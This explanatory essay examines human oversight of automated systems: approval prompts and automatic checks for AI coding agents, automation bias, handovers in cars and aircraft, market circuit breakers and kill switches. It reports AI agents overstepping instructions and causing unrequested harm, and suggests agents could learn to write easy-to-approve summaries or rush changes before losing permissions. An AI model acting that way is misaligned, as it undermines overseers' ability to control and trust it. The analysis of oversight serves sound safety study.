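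The model's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total by only six. If the testers' failures had been independent of the model's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the model missed. Those commands seem to have been harder for people too, so a person who reviews what the model lets through may add less than their average catch rate suggests.

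Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when agents run longer without interruption. The testers had no code of their own at risk and may have clicked more carelessly than a developer at work would. The company also reports on sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user didn't ask for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm.

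In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the automatic check missed 17%. Anthropic said the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves. The evidence is fairly strong that a good automatic check does better than a tired person clicking through prompts, but it does not show that the check does better than an attentive engineer who reads one important command a day.

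In auto mode, the user chooses the settings instead of approving each command. The company can name the person who chose the mode and wrote the list of forbidden actions, but it can no longer show that a person approved each command. For ordinary commands this loss is small, because approval had little value in the experiment.

### How often reviewers help

Laws and official guidance often rely on human reviewers doing better than these testers did. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An organisation can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. The seven documents that call for meaningful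 input do not define it precisely, but they suggest that the reviewer must understand the system, consider all the relevant information and be free to disagree.

Green argues that letting people overrule an algorithm does not usually improve decisions, because people are bad at judging when it is wrong. London police who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were right. When judges in several parts of the United States overrode algorithms, they often detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In the veto formula, the police had a low catch rate and the judges had a high rate of wrongful vetoes.

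Green also cites some positive evidence from an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His examples concern predictions about people, which a reviewer may have no quick way to check. A technician who can look up the backup timetable has an easier task. His main proposal, which applies to her as well, is that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of human oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. He would also require public review and approval of that evidence.

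The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) takes a similar view of unaided review in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience, so expertise does not remove automation bias. The EDPS adds that operators with the formal power to override a system may not use it because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. It recommends that institutions treat a system as if it were making decisions on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

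In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that human oversight of agents gets worse with use. Someone who supervises an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow a long plan and assess each request at the same time. They tend to take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. As they do less of the underlying work, they lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. If developers treat approvals as signs of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

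Mitchell and her colleagues argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, they write, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their point about authorisation is persuasive, but the article is a position paper without a new experiment, and some of its evidence is developers' own accounts of losing attention. The decline within a single session is better documented than a loss of skill over years.

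### Conditions under which review works

Most of this evidence comes from settings where reviewers get many requests, the machine's answer is already on the screen, no one tells reviewers about the errors they miss, and saying no has some drawback. An institution can change each of these conditions, so none of the evidence shows that people cannot review machine decisions.

A system can start by asking for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of an agent and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Mitchell and her colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and showing the reviewer all the changes together. This works if nothing in the unit takes effect before the review.

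Sending a reviewer fewer requests can save more, even if some errors never reach her. Suppose that 1,000 actions contain five errors, and an automatic filter sends her 100 of the actions, including four of the errors. If she catches 20% of the errors she sees, reviewing those 100 actions saves about 7,900 with the earlier figures. Reviewing all 1,000 would save about 9,000 if she still caught 20%, but only about 5 if the volume lowered her catch rate to 2%.

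The Singapore statement also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. An institution should not use the approval rate as proof of reliability, because tired users could approve 97% of an agent's requests even if it is unreliable.

A reviewer can also record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. This reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and leaves a record of where the two judgements differed. The hospital could show its technician the file changes and the backup timetable, and ask her to choose "attack", "harmless" or "unsure" before it displays the program's rating. An alert by itself reveals that rating, so the hospital would have to mix in some cases that the program rated harmless. The method takes time, so it suits a gate or a window of several minutes but not a window of five seconds. Mitchell and her colleagues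 also note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

An institution can plant errors among the requests to check whether a reviewer is still catching them. Planting 50 is much faster than waiting for 50 real ones, which would take about 10,000 requests if one in 200 contained an error. A reviewer who catches 20% of errors has about a 98% chance of catching at least five of the 50, while one who catches 2% has less than a 1% chance. The institution can therefore use five as the pass mark for judging whether the veto window is useful. If a reviewer catches fewer, it can give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her.

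The planted cases must be harmless if approved, as they were in Anthropic's experiment. They also make errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. Adding one planted error in every 50 requests to the real ones makes errors five times as frequent. Mitchell and her colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure itself. A reviewer could pass the test by refusing almost everything, so the institution must also count wrongful refusals.

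The last condition is that refusing must not be worse for the reviewer than approving. In the figures used for the veto formula, an error is 100 times as bad as a lost benefit, so an institution should want her to refuse whenever the chance of an error is above about 1%. But if she expects the same reprimand for a wrongful refusal as for a missed error, it is in her interest to approve until the chance of an error reaches 50%. Targets for the number of cases cleared give her even more reason to approve.

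The hospital could promise not to discipline anyone for a refusal made in good faith, and let the technician refuse without first phoning a manager. It should also choose reviewers who do not benefit from approval, unlike the user of a coding agent, who wants the task finished, or Citigroup's trader, who wanted the order placed. When an AI agent prepares supplier payments, the finance officer is a better reviewer than the buyer waiting for the goods.

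## Handing over control while the system is running

A finance officer can leave a payment waiting while she reads the invoice. A handover allows no such pause, because the process keeps running while control passes from the machine to a person. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres in every second its driver takes to look up from a film. A complete handover has six steps:

1. The machine detects that it is reaching a limit.
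2. It alerts the person.
3. It keeps control while the person gets ready.
4. It passes on the state of affairs.
5. It confirms that the person has taken over.
6. If nobody has, it performs a fallback action.

### What the message should contain

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act physically, lists six things a handover should communicate. They apply equally well to software. Suppose the hospital's network-defence program is halfway through containing an attack when it can no longer monitor part of the network, and hands the job to the on-call technician.

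| What to communicate | What the technician reads |
|---|---|
| Current state | 14 of 60 servers are read-only; the others are running normally |
| Detected hazard | Files are changing fast on the laboratory server |
| Active task | The program was disconnecting the backups to protect them |
| System limitations | It can no longer see traffic in the east wing |
| Available actions | Isolate the laboratory server, make it read-only or leave it alone |
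| Remaining response time | Six minutes until the laboratory loses today's results |

She learns from the last line whether she can investigate before acting. The framework also calls for a record of who or what was in control, when that changed, what information the change was based on, and whether the recipient actually took over. Without an explicit transfer, each side may expect the other to act.

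The framework is a survey and includes no experiment on how well people use such messages. Reading six lines takes perhaps 20 seconds, which is reasonable when six minutes are available but too long in a car that needs its driver within ten seconds.

### UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for handing control of a moving car back to the driver. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver may do something else but has to take over when the car signals, an arrangement called conditional automation. Mercedes-Benz obtained the first approval in December 2021, when the limit was 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the regulation has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h.

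A car starts a handover by issuing a *transition demand* to the driver. For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, which normally ends in a controlled stop.

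| Time since the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switches off films on its own screens and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, with a vibration or a jolt |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimum-risk manoeuvre |
| About 19 s, from 130 km/h | Comes to a standstill with its hazard lights on |

The last row assumes that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the highest rate normally intended for this manoeuvre under the regulation. It would cover about 520 metres in all. The driver can still take over while it brakes. The car searches for the safest stopping place it can reach, but stops in its own lane if it can't change lanes by itself. After a severe failure, it may start braking without waiting the ten seconds.

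The car has to brake or swerve by itself to avoid a sudden obstacle, because a driver given ten seconds to respond could take over too late. At 130 km/h, the car's sensors must detect obstacles at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in about four seconds. The regulation therefore reserves handovers for problems that the car can manage for a while.

It also requires the car to check that someone is there to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt, the car issues a transition demand. The car must also detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver and issues the demand after 15 seconds at most.

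To confirm the handover, the car must detect both a hand on the wheel and signs that the driver is attentive, such as looking mainly at the road or checking the mirrors. A driver can also take over by deliberately steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.

These checks are better than a button, but they confirm only posture and gaze, and a driver can look at a lane closure without yet understanding it. The required message also gives little information by the framework's standard, because it must include a picture of hands on a steering wheel but any explanation is optional. Drivers can partly make up for this by looking at the road, but they can't see that a sensor has failed.

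On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Regulation No. 157 remains in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes a proposal to exempt from it lane keeping systems already approved under the new regulation.

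### How long drivers take

Ten seconds seems ample compared with the average response time in experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 averages for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

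To find out what made drivers slower or faster, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Change in conditions | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | +0.29 s |
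| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound added to a visual alert, or used instead of it | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. Vibration had the same effect as sound. The findings on urgency and handheld devices are better supported, because they also appeared in comparisons between experiments and in a statistical model fitted to all the data. Switching off the car's screens does not stop a driver from using a handheld phone.

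The first row of the table means that drivers who have more time use more of it. They may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel. A short take-over time can therefore be a sign that the driver was rushed, and some of the studies found that rushed drivers braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should give drivers enough time, for instance with longer-range sensors, rather than treat a low average take-over time as a goal in itself.

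The average is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are most likely to crash. The 1.45 seconds describes how much the averages differed between conditions, not how much individual drivers differed. The averages left out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a slow response could not injure anyone.

An average takeover time doesn't show how many drivers respond much more slowly or not at all. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. The table gives a rough estimate of what those figures would mean for 10,000 transition demands. The estimate assumes that response times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, and that another 20 drivers are asleep or ill and never respond.

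| Time before the fallback action | Slow drivers who miss it | Drivers who never respond | Total fallback actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | About 2,880 | 20 | 2,900 |
| 10 s | About 120 | 20 | 140 |
| 15 s | About 6 | 20 | 26 |
| 20 s | Fewer than 1 | 20 | 20 |

Extending the deadline from five seconds to ten prevents about 2,760 fallback actions, whereas extending it from 15 to 20 prevents about six. No amount of extra time helps the last 20 drivers, so the fallback action has to be safe whatever the deadline. The real gains from extra time would be somewhat smaller, because drivers respond more slowly when they have longer.

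### When nobody is rushing

The experiment with older drivers comes from *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. The review also compares experiments that gave drivers different amounts of time to take over. In one from 2024, drivers given 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. The averages levelled off at about three seconds, but the experimenters recommended giving drivers the full 15.

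Drivers take control far more slowly when they have more time. In a 2018 experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. On the same log-normal assumption, only about one in ten took over within ten seconds. This suggests that drivers would choose to take much longer than ten seconds. It doesn't show that the slower drivers needed longer, since nothing pressed them to hurry.

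Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and then add a buffer:

time budget = predicted take-over time + buffer.

The buffer gives the driver time to steady the car and complete a manoeuvre after taking over. In ten experiments, take-over times averaged 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets were six seconds longer on average. Because the experimenters based their recommendations on different standards, the six-second average is a starting point for testing, not a measured requirement.

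Giving drivers too much time can also do harm, because they may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. The right amount also depends on speed. In one study, seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. Predicting the take-over time is the less certain part of the proposal. Sensors on the wheel and pedals can show whether a driver is physically ready, but measuring mental state, for example by heart rate, is still experimental.

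Drivers' physical readiness is easy to measure but reveals little about whether they understand the situation. The review cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. Liang and colleagues therefore treat a takeover as starting at the driver's first conscious input, usually a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than a tenth of the way. That input shows only that the driver has started to act, and the action may be wrong.

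### Air France 447

A pilot can take control promptly and clearly and still not understand the situation. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. This account follows the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings were no longer reliable. The captain was on his rest break. One of the two co-pilots in the cockpit announced that he had the controls, and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

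| Step | What happened on Air France 447 |
|---|---|
| Detect a limit | The system recognised that the airspeed readings were unreliable |
| Alert the person | An alarm announced that the autopilot had disconnected |
| Keep control meanwhile | The autopilot let go at once |
| Pass on the state of affairs | No fault message stated that the airspeed readings disagreed |
| Confirm the takeover | The co-pilot said that he had the controls |
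| Perform a fallback action | There was none |

The crew did not need to act quickly. The aircraft was flying level, the wrong readings lasted about a minute at most, and holding a normal pitch and thrust would have kept it flying. Crews on earlier flights had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and kept control. But the BEA concluded that surprise played a major part, and neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or for manual flying at high altitude.

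The BEA found that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled, although the stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning then became misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and started again when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose. At one point the other co-pilot took control, and the first took it back almost immediately without saying so.

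### The F-16's ground-collision avoidance

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System can take control from the pilot for a few seconds to prevent a crash. The US Air Force began fitting it in 2014, after developing it with NASA and Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb, then returns control.

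Earlier ground collision systems only warned the pilot, which doesn't help someone who is unconscious or wrongly believes the aircraft is climbing. In 2016, a student pilot training in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System started to pull his F-16 out of a steep dive while he was still unconscious. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. The company has an interest in that number, but it counts specific incidents in which an aircraft was about to hit the ground.

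NASA lists the design priorities, in order, as doing no harm, not impeding the pilot and avoiding collisions. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, so it rarely takes a decision away from a capable pilot who still wanted to make it. The pilot can also override the system.

After the recovery, the F-16 is upright and climbing, so the pilot has time to work out what happened. The Airbus was also in steady flight when its autopilot disconnected, but its crew did not know that they could safely leave it alone. A machine that returns control should therefore leave the process stable and show the person that it is stable.

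The design works because one brief action, climbing away from the ground, is nearly always right. Many processes have no such action. The hospital's nearest equivalent is to make a suspect server read-only, but that stops nurses from recording the doses they give.

### Loss of awareness and loss of skill

A person supervising a machine can lose situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, within minutes. Their skills fade over months or years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explained that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, which they now have the least practice handling.

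In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and fly by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with tasks that required thinking, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these thinking tasks.

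The study is small, but it is consistent with Air France 447, where the main failure was in diagnosis, and with the lumberjack effect, in which people who left more of the task to automation performed worse after it failed. Routine practice at the controls may therefore maintain the skill that was least likely to fade. After two years without practice, the hospital's technicians could probably still reconnect a server, but they are more likely to have forgotten how to tell a backup job from an attack without the program's rating.

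### Weighing the remedies

The driving experiments give some evidence that *practice* helps, since people took over about a second faster the second time. But many of them took over twice in the same session and may have been expecting the second takeover, so the result is weak evidence about a driver who last took over eight months ago.

Real handovers are usually too rare to provide practice. If the hospital's program hands over twice a year and six technicians share the on-call duty, each will face one every three years on average. Drilling each technician every three months would give them 12 practice handovers in that time. The drills should come without warning and hide the cause of the fault, so that technicians practise working out what is wrong. Drills take up staff time, and a drill on a live system can itself cause an outage.

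*Staged transfer* returns control in parts. Regulation No. 157 allows a car to keep correcting the steering after the driver takes over, gradually reducing its help so that the driver can get used to steering again. The hospital's program could similarly hand over the laboratory server first and keep protecting the others. This gives a person less to understand at once, but it may make it unclear who controls which part. The regulation limits this confusion by forbidding the car to switch automatically into another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. The hospital would need a display showing whether the program or the technician controls each server.

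*Earlier alerts* work well for events that the machine can predict, such as a motorway exit. For other events, they depend on how far ahead the machine can detect trouble. At 130 km/h, a driver who needs ten seconds would need a warning 360 metres before an obstacle, which is more than twice the minimum range of the car's sensors. Warnings from vehicles ahead could extend that range, but with more false alarms.

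The most dependable remedy is a design that stays safe even if the handover fails. The system can still request help, and a person's response may save time or improve the outcome. The new UN rules require something close to such a design for driverless cars, because there may be nobody on board who can drive.

This remedy is expensive, and sometimes nobody knows how to build it. A car that stops in its lane protects its passengers from one danger but may be hit from behind. According to the embodied-systems framework, stopping can also be unsafe for a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous, so it may have to set the load down or back away slowly instead. An aircraft cannot stop in flight. If it loses its airspeed readings, its autopilot could perhaps hold the last safe pitch and thrust for half a minute while the crew finds the fault, though engineers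 would have to show that this is safe in turbulence.

An institution can find out how much it depends on handovers by running its system in a simulator and leaving every request unanswered. Suppose the hospital replays 50 past incidents. In 46 of them the program keeps the servers read-only and the wards manage on paper, but in the other four a ward loses access to dose records it needs within minutes. Engineers could remove that dependence by giving the wards a separate copy of the records that stays readable during an incident. Until they do, the hospital needs a technician who is awake and trained for those cases whenever the program is running.

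## Pausing, stopping and restarting

A pause holds the process still, so nobody has to catch up with a changing situation, as they would in a handover. The designer has to decide what triggers the pause, what happens while it lasts and who may end it. A machine can control one of these steps and a person another.

Suppose the hospital's manager adds a pause to the network-defence program. If the program isolates five workstations within ten minutes, it can't isolate anything else, but it still monitors the network and raises alerts. The manager must also decide whether the five workstations stay disconnected during the pause, and whether the program can start isolating again after 30 minutes or only when someone allows it. Restarting automatically can defeat the purpose of the pause. If the program pauses at 3:10 a.m. and resumes at 3:40, it may start isolating workstations again before anyone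 has read the alert.

### Automatic pauses in US stock markets

US exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below its previous close. The current thresholds for a halt come from summaries in Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* and on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' notes. The example assumes the index closed at 6,000 the day before.

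| Level | Fall | Index value in the example | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | 15 minutes, if reached before 3:25 p.m. |
| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | 15 minutes, if reached before 3:25 p.m. |
| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | The rest of the day |

The exchanges and their regulator agreed on the thresholds for halting the market years in advance, so nobody decides on the day whether to halt it. The halt gives each trading firm 15 minutes to decide about its own orders. In that time a trader can read the news, phone a client, switch off a program or decide to buy. Trading then resumes whether or not the trader has finished.

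A separate system of price bands covers individual shares. The bands surround a reference price, which is roughly the average over the previous five minutes, and no trade may take place outside them. During most of the day, the band is 5% either way for most large companies' shares and 10% for most others. A share with a reference price of $50 and a 5% band can trade between $47.50 and $52.50. When buying or selling pushes quotes to the edge of the band, traders have 15 seconds to place orders that bring the price back inside. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share starts a five-minute pause. As the SEC (2026) explains, the bands prevent extreme trades and the pauses allow larger price changes that have a real cause.

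The bands have worked steadily enough that the exchanges' own review, the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, suggests no change to their widths. But they were built for the ordinary trading day, and some exchanges plan to open overnight. In August 2026 the SEC approved a phased set of overnight bands. People are less likely to be at their desks overnight, so the person who regains authority in an automatic pause may be asleep.

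### The crash of 6 May 2010

A five-second pause in trading helped end one of the fastest crashes in US market history. This account follows *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets.

The trouble began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. A fund company used an automatic program to sell 75,000 contracts as protection against a fall in share prices. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When other programs began rapidly trading contracts with each other, volume rose, so the fund company's program sold faster.

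| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling contracts worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, prices stabilise and a recovery soon begins |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
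| About 3:00 | Most individual shares have returned to near their earlier prices |

The software paused trading because it calculated that the next trades would move the price too far. During the five-second pause, some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. In slides shown at a meeting in May, the SEC and CFTC (2010) had also dated the start of the rebound to this pause. The pause did not affect the program that had set off the fall, which kept selling for several minutes as the market rose.

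That sequence is good evidence that the pause helped, though it is only one event and buyers might have returned without it. It is much weaker evidence that people used the time. The trader in the earlier example needed nine seconds just to cancel a faulty order. Someone with a finger already on a key could perhaps have acted within five seconds, but nobody could have found out why the market was falling. The journalist Kevin Drum (2010) remarked at the time that none of this was happening at human speed any more.

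According to the staff report, pauses give traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), a group of former regulators, economists and market executives, was more doubtful that traders could respond during such short pauses. It agreed that the five-second pause had worked, since electronic buy orders had arrived in time. But if they hadn't, the software would have paused the market again with wider limits, perhaps more than once, and only algorithms could have responded at each step. The committee recommended that regulators and exchanges consider following a short pause with a longer one if the first fails to attract buyers.

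The committee was right to separate pauses for programs from pauses for people. A five-second pause can let programs replace their orders, but people need minutes to understand bad news. The exchange could use the short pause for every sudden fall and the long one only for falls that continue, which would keep most interruptions brief.

People inside the trading firms did regain authority that afternoon. Many firms had programs that shut themselves down when prices moved too far or market data looked unreliable, and stayed off until senior staff had reviewed the situation and restarted them. This was sensible for a single firm, but when many did it at once, too few buyers remained for individual shares, and some trades took place at one cent or at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. A system of separate machines can therefore become more dangerous if they all stop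 for human review at the same moment. Robotaxis had a similar effect on San Francisco's streets when they waited for answers at dark traffic signals.

### When one venue slows and others trade on

The New York Stock Exchange already had liquidity replenishment points, which slowed or paused trading in a share whose price moved sharply so that more buyers and sellers could arrive. No other exchange used them. Euromoney's *FX comment*, written soon after the crash, described the regulators' early hypothesis that this mismatch had made it worse. Slowing one exchange might have calmed prices when most trading happened there, but by 2010 orders could go to other venues with fewer buyers. The final staff report gave this explanation less weight.

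Regulators responded by making exchanges pause together. From June 2010, if a large company's share price moved by 10% within five minutes, every venue stopped trading the stock for at least five minutes. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said in FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* that the aim was to stop all markets at once and give buyers and sellers time to trade at rational prices.

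The first version of the pause had two flaws that are easy to repeat elsewhere. As the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee pointed out, a single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, which did not prevent that trade. Everyone then had to wait five minutes, even if sensible orders had returned after one minute. Price bands fixed both problems by blocking the mistaken trade itself and letting the share leave the 15-second holding state as soon as the orders recover.

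*Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* (Benjamin Clapham and colleagues, 2017) found that coordinating trading halts across venues may matter less than regulators assumed. When Germany's main exchange interrupted trading in a share, trading also fell on the other venues, with no sign that the turbulence spread to them. Traders seem to have waited for the main exchange because they relied on its prices. This informal coordination would fail in a market without a dominant exchange, or where participants aren't watching one another.

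The hospital's programs don't monitor one another. If the manager pauses the network-defence program, a second program that filters e-mail may still be able to disconnect the same workstations. To pause all disconnections, she has to block them in the network equipment, where her envelope already applies, because if she pauses programs one at a time, she may overlook one that can still disconnect workstations.

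### Whether a pause can cause the fall it is meant to stop

If traders know that the market will close after falling by a certain amount, they have a reason to sell before it closes. Economists call this the magnet effect, because prices seem to be drawn towards the threshold.

An invented example shows how it might start. A market will halt for the day when the index is 5% down. An investor who sells in a hurry now gets a price 0.3% worse than by selling patiently. If the halt traps her, she expects to lose a further 2% by the next morning. Selling now is worthwhile when

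chance of a halt × 2% > 0.3%,

that is, when she puts the chance above 15%. With the index 3% down, she thinks the chance is 10% and waits. At 4% down it looks like 20%, and she sells. So do thousands of others who have made the same calculation, and their selling takes the index to 5%.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the effect arises even though every investor behaves rationally. The investors disagree about a share's prospects, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of it. These loans are safe only while the borrowers can sell at any moment, so the optimists have to reduce their borrowing before trading halts. They do this by selling shares to the pessimists, so the price at the threshold is what the pessimists think the share is worth. Since everyone can foresee this, the price begins to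 fall earlier.

In the model, the threshold narrows the daily price range by cutting off the deepest falls. But it also lowers the share's price relative to its dividends, makes the price more volatile and makes the market more likely to reach the threshold. A regulator who looked only at the daily range would miss these effects and think the rule had worked.

China's stock markets appear to have shown a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it closer. On 4 January 2016 the markets began operating a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. It did so again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, and only a minute or two after the 15-minute halt ended.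 The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the rule had not been the main reason for the fall but had produced a magnet effect.

The distance between the thresholds may explain much of this. After the first halt, at a 5% fall, Chinese shares had to fall only another 2.1% to reach the 7% threshold that ended trading for the day. In the United States, shares have to fall another 6.5% after the Level 1 halt at 7% to reach Level 2, which triggers another 15-minute halt. US markets reached Level 1 on four days in March 2020 and never reached Level 2, though the S&P 500 closed about 12% down on 16 March. These few days can't prove that wide spacing prevents a rush to sell, because the two countries' markets differ in many other ways. The Chinese rule also began during a sell-off, so nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it.

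The German results and the model are compatible because they concern different moments. Clapham and colleagues looked at what other venues did once an interruption had begun, whereas the model describes what investors do when they see one coming. The interruptions also differ. In the model, as in China at 7%, trading stops for the rest of the day. A German exchange typically replaces continuous trading in one share with a short auction, which collects orders and fills them at a single price. Sellers can still take part in the auction, so they have less reason to rush to sell before it starts.

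Studies of what happens after a trading pause can overstate its effect, because exchanges pause at extreme moments, which tend to be followed by calmer ones anyway. Suppose volatility drops by 50% after a typical pause, but also drops by 40% after equally sharp moves that stopped just short of the trigger. The pause itself then accounts for much less than the full 50% drop. An institution testing its own pauses should therefore compare what follows them with what follows near misses.

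In a system without traders, the same problem can arise when someone can foresee the pause and gain by acting first. An AI agent that loses its permissions after its tenth change in an hour has no reason to hurry unless its training rewards finishing the task. A department that knows the hospital freezes all software changes after three failures may push its own changes through after the second. Keeping the threshold secret would weaken that incentive, but staff then couldn't plan for the pause or check whether it had worked correctly. A short pause with a way to handle urgent cases is usually better than secrecy.

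### Stopping by hand

Automatic triggers cover only what somebody thought to measure, so an institution also needs a person who can stop the machine for a reason that nobody wrote down. EU law requires trading firms to have such a stop. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unfilled orders at every venue it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". Three other requirements make it usable:

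- The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.
- Its monitoring must produce an alert within five seconds of the event that calls for one.
- Its compliance staff must at all times be able to reach the people who can operate the stop, or be able to operate it themselves.

Such rules might have helped Knight Capital's staff in 2012, though no rule can ensure that the person on duty will recognise when to stop.

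Cancelling orders also leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought and sold. Suppose an algorithm is buying €10 million of shares and selling €10 million of index futures, so that losses on one side offset gains on the other. A trader stops it when it has bought €6 million and sold only €2 million. The firm now has €4 million of shares with no protection, and loses about €120,000 if the market falls 3%. Stopping may still be right if the algorithm is out of control, but the trader has to know that the unprotected shares still need to be dealt with.

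"Stop" can thus mean several different things, and a single red button hides the choice among them. The hospital could separate them as follows.

| Command | What stops | What harm may continue |
|---|---|---|
| No new isolations | The program can't disconnect any more machines | Machines already offline stay offline; real malware spreads |
| Reconnect everything | The network also restores the machines it had isolated | Any infected machine is back on the network |
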